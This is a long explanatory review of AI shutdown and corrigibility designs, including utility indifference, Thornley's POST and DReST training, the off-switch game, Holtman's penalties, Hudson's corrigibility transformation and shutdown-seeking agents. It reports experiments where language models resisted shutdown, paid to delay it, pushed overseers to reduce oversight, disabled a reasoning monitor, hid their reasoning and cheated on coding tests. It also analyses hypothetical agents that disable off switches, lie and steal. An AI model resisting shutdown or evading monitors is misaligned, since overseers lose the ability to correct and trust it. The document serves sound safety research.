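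Applying ordinary indifference twice can also remove useful incentives. Designers might try to stop an agent from distorting its probability estimates for extra compensation by making it indifferent to any change in those estimates. *Double indifference is better indifference* rejects this approach because the agent would then get no benefit from more accurate estimates.

Armstrong also tried to combine indifference with value learning, hoping for an agent that would want to learn its goal without influencing the answer. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether people want an office block worth 10 or a clinic worth 4. Adding 6 to the clinic's value would remove the agent's reason to steer people towards the block, but it would still gain by finding out which building they wanted. In *Learning values versus indifference*, Armstrong reports that this approach seemed to have many problems and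 that he couldn't get it to work properly.

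## Do agents with no preference about how long they run avoid these costs?

Utility indifference changes how much the agent values a press of the stop button. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes instead to train an agent that has no preference between running for a short time and a long time. The idea came from three theorems he published in 2024 about why agents that do have such preferences interfere with their off switches.

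### Three theorems about the button

The first theorem concerns a moment when the agent can influence only the chance of a press. It can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. Thorstad sets out six assumptions behind the theorem:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available (menu-independence).
- Its preferences are transitive, so they don't go round in a circle.
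- It prefers a higher chance of getting whatever it prefers.
- It doesn't mind if probability moves between two outcomes to which it is indifferent.
- It plans by predicting its later choices and working backwards.
- It doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what results.

An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. If it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is pressed, it will reliably press the button itself.

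The second theorem shows that useful agents will often have a preference about how long they run. It relies on *completeness*, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose the building robot prefers a run that ends on Friday with five floors built to one that ends on Friday with four. If it is indifferent between the four-floor run and a run that ends on Wednesday with three floors, it must prefer the five-floor run to the Wednesday run. The robot must therefore have a preference between the Wednesday run and at least one of the Friday runs.

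According to the third theorem, agents patient enough to be useful will give up something early on to prevent or cause a button press later, and more patient agents will give up more.

Designers can be sure that an agent will leave its button alone only if they make it violate at least one of the assumptions. Utility indifference violates menu-independence. If the robot can build only a plain block worth 7, the correction makes shutdown worth 7 too. If it can also build a better block worth 10, shutdown becomes worth 10, and the robot prefers shutdown to the plain block. Thornley chose to give up completeness instead.

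### Indifference and preferential gaps

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses X and sometimes Y.

Adding a small bonus to one of two options distinguishes two ways of lacking a preference between them. Someone who is indifferent between two envelopes, each containing three dollar bills, will take whichever one gets a fourth. But someone who can't decide between a career as an accountant and one as a clown probably still can't decide if the clown's salary goes up slightly. Thornley calls this second kind of lack a *preferential gap*, and an agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences.

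Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes putting a gap between runs of different lengths. A run, or *trajectory*, is everything that happens until shutdown, and its length is the time until then. An agent satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, if:

1. it has a preference between many pairs of runs of the same length, and
2. it lacks a preference between every pair of runs of different lengths.

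A POST robot prefers five floors by Friday to four by Friday. But it chooses at random between three floors by Wednesday and five by Friday, and would still do so if the Friday run produced ten.

### From certain runs to gambles

Thornley argues that an agent can choose at random between run lengths without choosing at random between allowing and resisting shutdown, because competent agents won't face choices between guaranteed run lengths. An agent that gave some length zero probability could never revise this, whatever evidence it saw, and might accept terrible bets against that length. A competent agent will therefore treat every length as possible whether it allows or resists shutdown, and the two options will differ in how likely they make each length.

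Thornley then argues that an agent won't accept a loss to change those probabilities. If an ice cream shop picked your free flavour by spinning a wheel, and you had no preference between the flavours, you wouldn't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. If an agent treats run lengths this way, POST leads to *neutrality*, meaning it never accepts a loss to shift probability between run lengths. The proof also uses a few conditions that Thornley expects competent agents to meet.

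One of his examples can be adapted to the building site. The robot can build one floor on Monday and two more on Tuesday, unless the manager stops it on Tuesday morning. Hiding the button would take all of Monday.

| | Stopped on Tuesday | Stopped on Wednesday | Expected floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 1 floor (90% likely) | 3 floors (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Hide the button | 0 floors (10% likely) | 2 floors (90% likely) | 1.8 |

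A robot that maximised expected floors would hide the button. A neutral robot compares the options separately for each day it might stop. Leaving the button alone gives it one more floor whichever day that is, so it leaves the button alone. Since resisting shutdown nearly always uses some resources, Thornley concludes that neutral agents will almost never resist.

Neutrality doesn't settle cases where one action is better for short runs and another is better for long ones. Thornley derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+, for these cases. The agent calculates each action's expected utility for each possible run length and adds the results, ignoring how likely each length is. In the table, leaving the button alone scores 1 + 3 = 4 and hiding it scores 0 + 2 = 2.

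Designers can give some lengths more weight than others by training the agent to value a floor more highly in runs of those lengths. Neutrality+ therefore resembles the fixed weights on U_N and U_S discussed earlier and has some of the same faults.

### Training an agent to vary its run length

Thornley considers POST's training method an advantage, whereas Armstrong and Holtman specify a utility function without explaining how to instil it. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), by Thornley and four co-authors, introduced the method, which uses a reward called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST).

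Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, applied it to agents built on neural networks. Their agents collect coins in small grids. Each run ends after a set number of steps, unless the agent walks onto a button that delays shutdown. The agent plays the same grid 32 times in a row, and a coin of value c earns it:

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it has chosen, so longer runs have no built-in advantage. The other factor penalises repetition. It depends on the number of the current attempt (i), the number of available lengths (k), how many times the agent has already chosen this length (n), and a constant λ between 0 and 1. With two lengths and λ at 0.8, after two long runs the agent's next reward is multiplied by 0.8 if it chooses another long run and by 1.25 if it chooses a short one.

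In one grid, a run lasts two steps, pressing the button adds a third step, and there are coins worth 2 and 4. The ideal agent presses the button half the time, collecting the coin worth 4 when it does and the coin worth 2 when it doesn't.

Cullen and colleagues score agents on two measures, where p(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l:

Neutrality = −Σ p(l) × log₂ p(l)

Usefulness = Σ p(l) × (coins it expects to collect at length l ÷ most it could collect at length l)

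When there are two possible run lengths, Neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is 1 if the agent always collects as much as it can in the length it chooses. Cullen and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps, then tested them on new grids. The figures are averages over five training runs.

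| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

A Neutrality of 0.75 is roughly what an agent would get by choosing one of two lengths 79% of the time, so these agents were far from choosing evenly. The DReST agents also scored higher on Usefulness than the ordinary agents, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, and the researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from overfitting to those grids.

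### Language models that pay to delay shutdown

A later write-up of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes training two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. Each prompt offered a good and a bad short run and a good and a bad long run. When tested on 500 prompts about new kinds of task, both trained models almost always avoided the bad options and chose about equally between the good short run and the good long one.

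Another 500 prompts tested neutrality itself, which the training hadn't directly rewarded. In these, a model could make a later shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score at every run length. This trade always raised its overall expected score, as hiding the button does for the building robot.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a long run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
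| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest answer | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

The bottom row overstates how close these models came to neutrality. A neutral agent would never pay to delay shutdown, but they still gave paying a probability of 23% to 30%. If they answered by sampling from those probabilities, they would pay about a quarter of the time. In an earlier experiment, Cullen and colleagues gave a smaller Llama model the option of influencing a human overseer to reduce oversight. Training lowered the rate at which it did so from 91% to 47%.

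In the control prompts, delaying shutdown also improved the model's score at every run length. The trained Qwen model favoured the delay, as neutrality requires. The trained Llama model was reluctant to delay, which the researchers count as overgeneralising. Llama's reluctance is arguably better for someone who wants a working off switch.

### Would a neutral robot keep its off switch working?

Like the indifferent robot, a neutral robot would strip the copper out of the stop button's cable, because the copper is worth having however long the run lasts. The preferential gap doesn't prevent this. It makes the robot ignore small bonuses when choosing between runs of different lengths whose outcomes are certain, but in practice the robot chooses between gambles, and it compares those separately for each possible length.

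Thornley calls this kind of case accidental resistance. In his example, an agent that cares only about paperclips builds a factory on top of its off switch because that is the most convenient site. He recommends having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance. This is sensible, though designers would have to keep checking that they all still work as the agent changes its surroundings.

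Neutrality also gives the robot a reason not to mend a frayed cable. Mending it uses crane time worth 0.01 at every run length, and its only other effect is to make an early shutdown more likely. A neutral agent never accepts a loss at every run length just to shift probability between run lengths, so the robot won't mend the cable. It won't accept a loss to damage the cable either, so it behaves just as the indifferent robot did.

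Preparing for a shutdown is different from making one more likely. Thornley points out that a Neutrality+ robot, unlike Armstrong's and Holtman's agents, takes early shutdowns into account. If it cares enough about what happens after the button is pressed, it will write a stop function for its cranes. With the earlier figures and equal weights, its score is 9.9 + 0 = 9.9 if it includes the function and 10 − 1,000 = −990 if it doesn't.

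But this depends on the robot having the right preferences about short runs. In Thornley's examples, the agent's score stops at shutdown, and a robot scored that way would leave out the function to save the 0.1. A robot that cared about floors built after its own shutdown would have a positive reason to build cranes that nobody could stop. POST is meant as a safeguard for when an agent's other preferences turn out wrong, so designers can't count on the robot caring about the right things after the button is pressed.

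The same issue arises with successors. POST by itself gives no guarantees about subagents, according to one answer in an exchange under *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, since an agent will create them if that looks good enough at every run length. Thornley replies that the easiest way for an agent to make a capable new agent is to copy itself, and an exact copy would also be neutral. Creating an equally capable agent that isn't neutral would probably require training, which people could watch for. This seems fair for successors as capable as the original, but it doesn't cover the crane software, where leaving out the stop function takes less work than writing it.

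### Motors, main fuses and beliefs

A neutral agent looks after its abilities. Thornley imagines a robot that collects rubbish and is certain to be shut down at step 5. If it crosses a busy road immediately, it has a 50% chance of earning 1 at each of four steps and a 50% chance of being disabled and earning nothing. If it waits one step for the traffic to clear, it earns 1 at each of the other three. Crossing immediately earns 2 on average and waiting earns 3, so the robot waits. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the arrival of a specific signal, so the accident wouldn't count as a shutdown. The two options therefore have the same run length, and the robot can prefer one to the other.

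A neutral building robot would avoid the wet concrete for the same reason, unlike the Q-learning robot. But if only the button sends the signal, pulling the main fuse also counts as an accident, so the robot has a reason to lock the fuse box. Yudkowsky found this problem in Taylor's design. Designers who follow Thornley's advice to have several off switches need a definition of shutdown that includes all of them. A thief who can send the genuine signal creates the opposite problem, because a neutral robot won't give up anything to stop him.

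Other interventions on cognition also fall outside the definition. If an engineer's mistaken edit to the ground data while the robot is running would lower the value of the block from 10 to 7 without changing when the robot shuts down, the robot has an ordinary reason to object. It therefore still has an interest in accurate data, which the correction term removed. But it will also resist useful changes to its goal, so people have to shut it down before they retrain it, as Thornley intends.

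Like an indifferent agent, a neutral one can have accurate beliefs about the chance that its shutdown button will be pressed without acting on them. Thornley regards this as an advantage over giving the agent a false belief that shutdown is impossible, which might also lead it to change its other beliefs to fit.

Ignoring the chance of a press can still lead to poor planning. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. Neutrality+ favours investing, which scores 0 + 3, over taking the dollar, which scores 1 + 1. That is the right choice in the example, where the chance of being shut down first is 1%. If the chance were 99%, investing would be worth 3 cents on average and taking the dollar would be worth $1, but the scores under Neutrality+ would be the same. Thornley criticises Armstrong's and Holtman's agents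 for making long-term investments when they are very likely to be shut down first. His own agent avoids this only if its weights happen to match the real chances.

### Stealing openly and keeping quiet

Thornley admits that neutral agents can be reckless. Suppose an agent that manages a user's money can earn $1 legally or steal $2, and will earn another $100 at the next step if it is still running. Stealing raises the chance that people shut it down before then from 1% to 99%, so it yields $3 on average, compared with $100 for honest work. The neutral agent steals anyway, because stealing leaves it a dollar richer if it is shut down and a dollar richer if it keeps running.

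He answers that people can shut the agent down, since it won't resist, and retrain it to care about the law. They can repeat this for each new kind of bad behaviour. The plan works for mistakes that people notice and survive, but seems weaker for an action that does irreversible harm before anyone can shut the agent down.

Neutral agents also manage the news, like the agent that built an arm to press its button on tails. Suppose good news would let an agent earn 3 more, but people would probably shut it down first. Before the news arrives, the agent can build a helper that will resist shutdown if the news is good. In Thornley's figures, this raises the agent's average earnings in long runs from 2.5 to 3.33 and leaves them at 2 in short runs. If the agent gives long and short runs equal weight, it will build the helper as long as doing so loses it less than about 0.42.

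Thornley expects such commitments to be rare because they use resources. He also expects a neutral agent to make them openly if hiding the helper takes any extra effort, even if building it openly raises the chance of immediate shutdown from 1% to 99%. If the commitment that uses the fewest resources is a hidden one, he thinks the agent will probably commit to shutting itself down unless the news is extremely good. That would be fairly harmless, but a robot that abandoned most building jobs would not be very useful.

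This protects against elaborate deception, but concealment doesn't always take extra effort. A neutral robot won't use crane time to report the frayed cable, and like the indifferent robot, it has a reason to lie about the button if a truthful answer would delay the work.

### What longer runs would have produced

Thorstad objects that POST makes agents less useful. He describes a grid where a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect both coins. A DReST agent presses it only half the time. Both get the maximum Usefulness score, because each collects everything it can in a run of the length it chose, but the ordinary agent collects more coins on average. The gap grows without limit as designers add coins that only the longer run can reach.

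Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that he will be better off not having paid his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. You would rather have kept the money whether or not your windscreen is smashed, but paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thornley replies that refusing is a mistake only because you prefer paying and having an intact windscreen to keeping the money and having a smashed one. A POST agent has no such preference between a longer run and a shorter one.

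That answers the charge that the agent is irrational, but it doesn't help a user who would have liked the extra coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the number of coins collected would be closer to what people usually mean by usefulness, but an agent that did well on that measure would have to prefer longer runs, and might then resist shutdown.

The grid also exaggerates how randomly Thornley's agents would behave in practice, since deployed agents choose between gambles and don't pick a run length at random. But they may still give up something valuable. Suppose the manager will switch off the building robot on Wednesday, when the site's permit expires, and the robot could extend the permit to Friday by making a phone call. The manager would like the two extra days of work, but a neutral robot won't make the call if it takes any time away from building.

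### Do the theorems show that shutdown is hard?

Thorstad also doubts that designers need to give up so much. He is concerned with shutdown requests made to prevent a catastrophe, and he points out that nobody has asked the agent in Thornley's first theorem to do anything. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that prefers to keep running might prefer to stop once someone asks, because the request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous. An agent that respects people's wishes also won't be indifferent to whether it tampers with the button after a request, so it violates the last of the six assumptions.

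Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to be reliably averse to tampering with its shutdown button. Thorstad responds that such training is necessary only if the agent would otherwise cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop, and that the theorem doesn't establish that it would. Thorstad is right about the theorem, but Thornley offers POST for the case in which training has failed to make an agent care about what people want, so they mostly disagree about how likely that failure is.

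Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training, and show that most such functions can favour avoiding shutdown in a new situation. Thorstad thinks this underestimates how well agents generalise, since a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one.

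Experiments on current language models haven't settled this question. In the study by Schlatter and colleagues described at the start, Grok 4 still got around the shutdown in 67% of runs when it was told more clearly to allow it even if this interrupted the task. The rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over everything else. Thorstad notes that the task was harmless, that this is one study of one task, and that most of the resistance that persisted despite instructions came from a single model.

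Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that the models may have resisted shutdown because their instructions were ambiguous. According to Thorstad, the two researchers also eliminated the resistance by telling three models that they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them. A model trying to preserve itself would presumably have resisted more when told this.

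Biyani and colleagues' results fit this explanation less well, because most failures in their recorded developer sessions came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Those models had no reason to doubt who was asking, but they may have been unsure whether to finish the task first. If that uncertainty caused the failures, a clearer instruction might be enough for current models. Neutrality about run length would then matter mainly for later agents that understand the instruction and still have a reason to disobey it.

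## Can an agent be given a reason to keep correction working?

Neither an indifferent robot nor a neutral one repairs the frayed cable to its stop button, because neither gains anything from a button that works. Giving the robot something to gain from a working button could fix this, but the robot may then also gain by pressing the button itself or by influencing whoever presses it. Researchers have tried leaving the robot unsure of its goal, penalising it for losing the means to stop well, giving it a small bonus for accepting changes, and making shutdown the goal itself.

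### A robot that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the single-robot version of the choice that Agrawal and colleagues' agents face. The robot is supposed to maximise the value of its action to a person, but doesn't know what that value is. It can act, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person's decision.

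*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that she accepts, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18 on average.

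The difference of 8 comes from the bad bookings that Alice prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its action might be either good or bad (Theorem 1).

This gives the robot, Rob, a reason to mend a broken cable. If Alice could refuse only by pressing a button whose cable was broken, Rob's bookings would go ahead whether or not she pressed it, and they would be worth 10 instead of 18. Rob would therefore give up as much as 8 to mend the cable. It wouldn't press the button itself, because that would be worth 0 instead of 18.

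Rob also has a reason to keep Alice informed. Suppose she knows so little about the hotel that she gives the wrong answer one time in five. Asking her is then worth 0.8 × 18 − 0.2 × 8 = 12.8, so telling her what she needs to know is worth up to 5.2 to Rob.

An agent with this design still values what happens after the button is pressed, so a construction robot would write the stop function for its cranes and turn down the steel order, as long as it knew that the manager cared about runaway cranes and cancellation charges.

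The incentive exists only if a button press gives the robot information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if lightning pressed the button at random, the robot would never do better by waiting than by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off.

### What happens when the robot is confident

The more certain the robot is, the less it gains by asking. Suppose Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking without asking is then worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so a working button is worth only 0.5 to Rob.

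Neth shows that a small chance of error can outweigh this. Alice's answer might mislead Rob because the line is noisy, because she is lying, or because she is deceiving herself. If it does so with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, and Rob does better by not asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. At 2%, asking is worth 39.68, so Rob would give up as much as 0.32 to remove the button. With the wider range of −40 to 60, Rob would keep asking until the error rate reached about 31%.

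Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot shouldn't always defer. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. For a robot whose beliefs follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they calculate the incentive to wait as:

σ² × (how strongly the person's approval rises with the action's value) − |μ| × (the chance that the person overrules the robot)

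The second term is what the robot would lose if people overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and then decide for itself, it would always be willing to listen. But at an error rate of 2%, it would book the hotel whatever she said, which Neth calls "cold comfort". Some agents wouldn't value listening at all, such as those that give extra weight to the worst case or doubt they will update their beliefs correctly.

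According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a robot may avoid shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational, if each knows something the other doesn't. For instance, the manager might sensibly stop a crane because of the wind, when only the robot knows that the load is safer in the air.

This design originally appealed to people because nobody would have to write down the right goal. Neth objects that designers must instead write down the right starting beliefs about people's goals, which is presumably just as hard. If those beliefs are overconfident, the robot might not ask anyone before carrying out a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

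Carey's game with the safe and risky routes shows how badly this can go. The system with the sign error is uncertain about the person's wishes, but nothing it could learn about them would change its choice of the risky route, so it ignores her order to shut down. Uncertainty helps only if the system considers the truth possible. Carey therefore argues that shutdown should depend on one small, verified module rather than on all of the system's beliefs and values being right.

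The incentive may also wear off as the robot learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about its goal. If the robot has other sources, they say, it might disable its off switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

Designers could keep the robot uncertain, but this makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty made it more likely to wait but worse at choosing what to do, and the value it produced fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

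### Penalising the loss of a good shutdown

Holtman keeps the correction term and adds a penalty. With the correction term alone, the agent in his simulated car factory stopped lobbying over when the button would be pressed, no matter how effective lobbying was.

Holtman also made the agent's reward function part of the simulated world, so that the agent or something else could change it. He thinks Soares and colleagues reached their pessimistic conclusion about preserving shutdown partly because the reward function in their model is outside the world, where nothing can damage it.

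When Holtman gave the agent a chance to rewrite its goals, it refused changes that would alter its behaviour and was indifferent to the rest. Before the button was pressed, the agent received a reward of 2 for petrol cars and 1 for electric cars. It was indifferent to raising the reward for electric cars to 1.5, but it refused to raise it to 2, because its later self might then build electric cars before the press. It protected its goal for after the press in the same way.

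This protection is compatible with the correction term, which subtracts what an agent with the proper post-press goal could achieve. If the agent damages that goal, its later self will achieve less, and the correction won't make up the difference. But if the agent loses a tool, even an agent with the proper goal would achieve less, so the correction grows and makes up for the loss.

The simulations show this neglect of tools. In one, a process will disable electric-car production at step 10 unless the agent stops it at step 3, which would mean building one car fewer. With the correction alone, the agent doesn't stop the process and so builds no cars from step 10 onward.

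Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 at any step before the press where an agent with the post-press goal could no longer earn at least 5. With this penalty, the agent gives up the car and protects the equipment. It doesn't start lobbying again, because the estimate used in the correction, of how things would have gone without a press, includes the same penalty.

The penalty also affects what the agent builds. The agent could add a second petrol-car line with or without a stop function, and both options were equally expensive. With only the correction, it had no preference, but with the penalty, it chose the line with the stop function. Holtman got the same choice by multiplying the correction by 0.9, but that agent also lobbied a little, much like the building robot with the ε repair.

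On the building site, suppose the designers set the minimum value of a shutdown at −10. Leaving out the cranes' stop function would make a shutdown worth −1,000 and incur the penalty, so the robot would write the function. However, a shutdown worth −9 would be as good to the robot as one worth 0, so it wouldn't give up even 0.01 of crane time to raise the value from −9 to 0. The penalty could also make the robot too careful, because a one in a thousand chance of incurring it counts as a loss of 10, which is as much as the whole office block is worth.

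The penalty doesn't give the robot a reason to repair the frayed cable either. The penalty depends on how well an agent that already had the post-press goal would do, and a broken button doesn't change that. In simulations without the penalty, the agent pressed or disabled its button as soon as doing so increased that step's output by 1%.

Holtman's main protection for the button is physical. An operations centre regularly sends the agent a signed message permitting it to continue its normal work, and the agent treats a missing message as a button press. A frayed cable would then stop the agent instead of leaving it running with no working stop button.

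Holtman proves that before the press, the agent behaves exactly like one with the normal goal, including the penalty, and that after the press, it behaves exactly like one with the post-press goal. The proof assumes that the agent can always act optimally without changing its reward function, and that the rest of the world responds in the same way whichever of these goals the agent has. These assumptions exclude what Holtman calls the Unstoppable Weasel, which chews through the agent's wiring whatever the agent does.

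It also excludes a cat that offers bribes. In the simulations, the agent agreed to delete its correction term in return for six extra petrol cars, then began lobbying. Adding a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function raised the bribe needed to 5,006 cars. But Holtman warns that a blackmailer could exploit such a penalty by threatening to alter the reward function unless the agent handed over two cars. The agent would hand them over even if the threat wasn't very credible.

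Subagents remain a weak point. The post-press goal counts only finished cars, so the agent has no reason to give a stop function to a subagent that makes only petrol engines. Holtman expects advanced agents to want control over their subagents anyway, in case their own plans change, and relies on this expectation to meet the requirement about successors.

### Paying the agent to accept changes

Hudson's corrigibility transformation first lets the agent refuse any request to change without losing anything. With each action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or refuse such requests. Whether it accepts or refuses, its reward is its own estimate of how well it would do by its original goal if it took the action and refused all requests. Accepting adds a small bonus, δ. The agent receives its reward before carrying out the action and gives no weight to later rewards, so it has nothing to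 gain by preserving its goal.

Suppose there is a one in five chance that the manager stops the job, hiding the button prevents this but uses crane time worth 0.1, and δ is 0.01.

| The robot's choice | Value by its original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Build and refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Build and accept requests | 8 | 10.01 |
| Hide the button and refuse requests | 9.9 | 9.9 |
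| Hide the button and accept requests | 9.9 | 9.91 |

The robot builds and accepts requests. It has no reason to frighten the manager into pressing the button, because it earns the bonus for being willing to accept a request, whether or not one comes. It also wouldn't build an arm to press the button when a coin lands tails, because the estimate assumes that it refuses the resulting request, so the bad news would still count.

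Hudson says this meets all five requirements except the one about successors. Until the first request arrives, the transformed agent pursues its original goal as well as the untransformed one does, provided the world responds to what the agent does and not to which goal it has. The transformed agent also lets people interrupt it in the middle of an action.

But an agent that rates its actions as if it will refuse every request again plans as if no button press will take effect. The building robot would still leave out the cranes' stop function to save 0.1, and strip the copper from the button's cable. Hudson acknowledges that the agent may prevent shutdown as a side effect, and recommends ensuring that disrupting the channel leaves the agent at least slightly worse off. If the manager would respond to a refusal by trying to pull the main fuse, the robot would also have a reason to lock the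 fuse box, as in Taylor's design.

Hudson's extension to successors adds a penalty, larger than any possible gain, for creating an agent that isn't corrigible and doesn't pass corrigibility on. The original agent can also refuse requests on behalf of agents it creates, so it loses nothing by making them corrigible. The penalty requires a list of the actions that create incorrigible agents. Hudson suggests that, for now, the list could cover training a neural network on an incorrigible goal, which would leave out writing an ordinary crane program.

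In Hudson's first experiment, an agent had to cross two tiles, each with a 90% chance of shutting it down. Only one was an official channel, and the agent was supposed to disable the other. Hudson trained each design 64 times. With both tiles active, the transformed agents accepted an official shutdown in 89% of tests, compared with 6% for ordinary agents and 9% for agents that earned a large reward for accepting. Agents that couldn't refuse official requests disabled the official channel in 62.5% of tests.

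In the second experiment, agents picked fruit. An agent that picked unripe fruit under supervision was usually asked to switch to picking only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, transformed agents accepted the request in 98% of runs. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervision and picked an average of 0.33 fruits per run while supervised, compared with 7.82 for ordinary agents.

Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, while a monitor read their reasoning. When the models were told to pass the tests without getting caught and were given a way to disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With a prompt based on the transformation, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to hide their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated in about 92% of tasks, but openly.

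This is weaker evidence than the tile experiment. The prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor", so the low rate of disabling it may show only that they followed an instruction. The fall in concealment is more interesting because that instruction didn't mention hiding anything, although another part of the prompt suggested that obfuscation could help them avoid detection.

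### Making shutdown the goal

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes an agent whose only final goal is to shut down. Its designers put barriers in the way of shutdown and remove them when the agent has done useful work. They might keep the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. An agent without that skill has to earn access. If it acquires the skill, it opens the safe and shuts itself down, which also alerts people to what it can do.

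Goldstein and Robinson think such an agent would be easier to train than an indifferent one, because developers can reward it for pressing a button without balancing two goals precisely. They also expect it to avoid a problem with many modest goals. An agent that has made a thousand paperclips can keep using resources to check that it has made them, which an agent that has shut down can't do.

A shutdown-seeking robot would certainly mend the frayed cable, but it would also have a reason to behave dangerously in order to get shut down. Suppose a shutdown is worth 1 to it today and loses 1% of its value with each day of delay. A shutdown that it must work 100 days to earn is worth about 0.37 now, while one that it gets immediately by swinging a crane over the manager's hut is worth 1.

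Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers can arrange for misbehaviour to be a poor way of getting shut down. They suggest a "slow shutdown", in which the agent has too little computing power to do anything but does not yet count as off. Threatening the manager would be worth only about 0.22 if it led to 150 days in this state, so the robot would do better to finish the job. If the designers get the environment wrong, they can study the failure after the agent shuts down and try again.

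This works when people survive the misbehaviour and respond with the slow shutdown instead of pulling the fuse. Goldstein and Robinson themselves mention an agent that uses a bomb to destroy itself and many people. Another agent might regard every copy of itself as part of itself, and try to destroy the world to make sure no copy was left running.

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) tries to reduce these risks with two nested sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can do. The inner sandbox is weak enough that any worrying ability would let the agent escape it and reach a simple shutdown button outside. The outer one is as strong as possible. The agent's secondary goal, in case it can't shut down, is to be helpful.

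Conitzer still sees ways for such an agent to do harm. It might delay its shutdown while it changes the world to make success more certain, or build other AI systems to check that it is off. People would want it to shut down quickly and without side effects, but that is hard to specify. An agent might also spend all its time looking for a way out, although Conitzer thinks designers could make giving up after a short while and getting on with its work the agent's best option.

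An informal proof in Conitzer's paper requires many things to go right. Designers must anticipate every dangerous ability and provide a way out of the inner sandbox that takes less ability. They must also test an agent that can get out before they build one that is dangerous. The tested agent must then immediately leave and press the button, and people must respond by not building anything stronger. Conitzer worries that developers would instead keep strengthening the inner sandbox to get more work out of their agents.

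*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) points out that training may also lead an agent to value steps towards shutdown for their own sake, and then to keep running so that it can take more of them.

If shutdown is too easy, the agent is safe but does little work, as *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes. In Carey's game, for example, a system that earns a large reward for shutting down does so whether or not it is faulty, and the person gets 0, compared with an average of 0.9 from a system hard-coded to obey the button.

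A shutdown-seeking agent also isn't corrigible in the broader sense. Goldstein and Robinson concede that it may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, because losing that goal would make it less likely to shut down.

### How the four designs compare

The table applies each design to the building robot. Several entries are inferences from how the designs work, because nobody has tested all four on the same problems.

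| Design | Off switch | Abilities | Beliefs | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain about its goal | Maintains it while the manager's decisions are informative enough | Protects whatever it expects people to value, before or after a press | Wants to learn what people want | Informs the manager if that improves her decisions, but may bypass her if it is confident |
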